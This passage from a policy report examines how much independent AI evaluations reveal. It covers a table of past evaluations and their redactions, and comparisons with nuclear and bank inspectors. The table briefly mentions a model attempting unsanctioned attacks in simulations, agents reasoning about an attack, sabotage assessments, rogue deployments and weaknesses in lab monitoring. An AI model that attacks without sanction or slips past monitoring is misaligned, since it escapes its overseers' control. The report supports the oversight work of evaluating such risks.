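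They propose giving different readers different versions of a report. The company and an oversight body would get everything. A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a standard statement of what the evaluators tested, the result and its limits. This would help the employer, but the public would still see only a summary.

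New laws could bring in a few more outside evaluators. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets the state designate organisations as qualified verifiers, and Connecticut is to select up to five for a pilot. A group without connections at a lab could therefore get official recognition, but the California law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

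### What came out and what stayed inside

The table lists some of the main work since 2023. Its last column includes only information that outsiders know, or can reasonably infer, they didn't receive.

| Work | What became public | What stayed with the evaluators, the labs or the government |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's tests of GPT-4, March 2023 | Examples of the tasks and the conclusion that the model was ineffective at replicating itself | Anything the labs didn't agree to release |
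| UK institute's tests of five models, May 2024 | Scores on hacking, science and safeguards | Which company made which model |
| US and UK report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Methods and detailed results | All the British biology findings |
| METR's advice on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | METR's summary of its advice | The full advice |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | METR's criticisms, and that its questions had exposed a mistake about training | Anthropic's checklist answers and its estimate of effective compute |
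| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR's conclusion on rogue deployments, and weaknesses in monitoring | Four private reports, unmarked redactions and the name of any lab that left |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | The scale of the attack and how agents reasoned about it, from Wijk and colleagues | Most of the quotations from the agents' reasoning, and some context about training |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | A broad summary of the weaknesses, reported by CNA | The 61-page report and the extent of OpenAI's redactions |
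| UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | That it attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier models | The terms on which OpenAI gave access |
| METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | An estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| CAISI's evaluations, more than 40 by May 2026 | Two joint reports on partners' models, a report on DeepSeek's, and some fixes that labs described | Nearly all the other results |

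Most of the middle column supports the first argument. No customer could have measured the speed of Anthropic's research or read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's agents. The tests of five models in 2024 are a partial exception, because anyone could have run similar tests on models that were already on sale.

Since May 2024, evaluators have shifted from withholding the names of the labs towards withholding the evidence behind their conclusions. This change helps customers who want to know which company has a problem. It helps rival researchers less, because they need the data to check the conclusions.

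The table probably makes the field look more open than it is, because it can't include work whose existence nobody disclosed. CAISI's row comes closest to measuring this hidden work, and only because the government published a total.

### Nuclear plants and banks

Much of the debate in late 2026 was about putting evaluators inside labs. Two older American regulatory systems already have resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently inside national banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

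Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have a legal right to roughly the access that Sam Altman promised evaluators. A nuclear plant's operator must give them an office and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Staff aren't allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

The NRC then publishes most of what its inspectors find. Anyone can look up a plant's inspection reports, which include problems of very low safety significance and rate each finding by how serious it is. If a company wants the NRC to withhold a trade secret, it has to explain why in writing, and the NRC decides. The main exception is the details of security weaknesses that could help someone attack a plant, which the NRC withholds.

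Bank examiners also read confidential records and question staff, but the public doesn't see their reports. An examination report belongs to the regulator, and even the bank generally can't publish it without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for such reports. The usual defence of this secrecy is that a bad rating could start a run on a bank, and that bankers would tell examiners less if they expected their answers to be published. The public can see formal enforcement orders and the financial statements that banks have to file.

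This secrecy can do harm. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors learned this seven weeks later from the Federal Reserve's review. Publishing the warnings earlier might have forced the bank to fix its problems, or it might just have started the bank run sooner.

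Inspectors work on site at both nuclear plants and banks. The public can read about a valve at a nuclear plant but not about a bank's weak controls because the two industries have different rules on disclosing inspectors' reports. An evaluator working on site at a frontier lab may likewise learn a great deal without the public hearing any of it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, but its publication terms are closer to the NRC's. The important difference is that the NRC decides on redactions for nuclear plants, while Anthropic decides on them itself and METR can only object in public. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a neutral authority with binding powers to settle disputes over what evaluators may see. Labs and evaluators could use a similar authority for redactions.

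The nuclear model would not transfer easily to AI labs. Reactor designs change slowly, and a plant doesn't usually lose customers because a competitor has read its inspection report, whereas a lab's training method can be very valuable for a few months before it becomes common knowledge. Publishing inspection reports also doesn't reveal problems that inspectors miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, even though the plant had resident inspectors while this was happening.

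Secrecy is also easier to justify for banks than for labs, because bank regulators can act on what they find. They can order a bank to change its practices or remove its managers without telling the public what first drew their attention. A private evaluator has no such power over a lab, so if it also can't publish an alarming finding, it depends on the lab to act on it.
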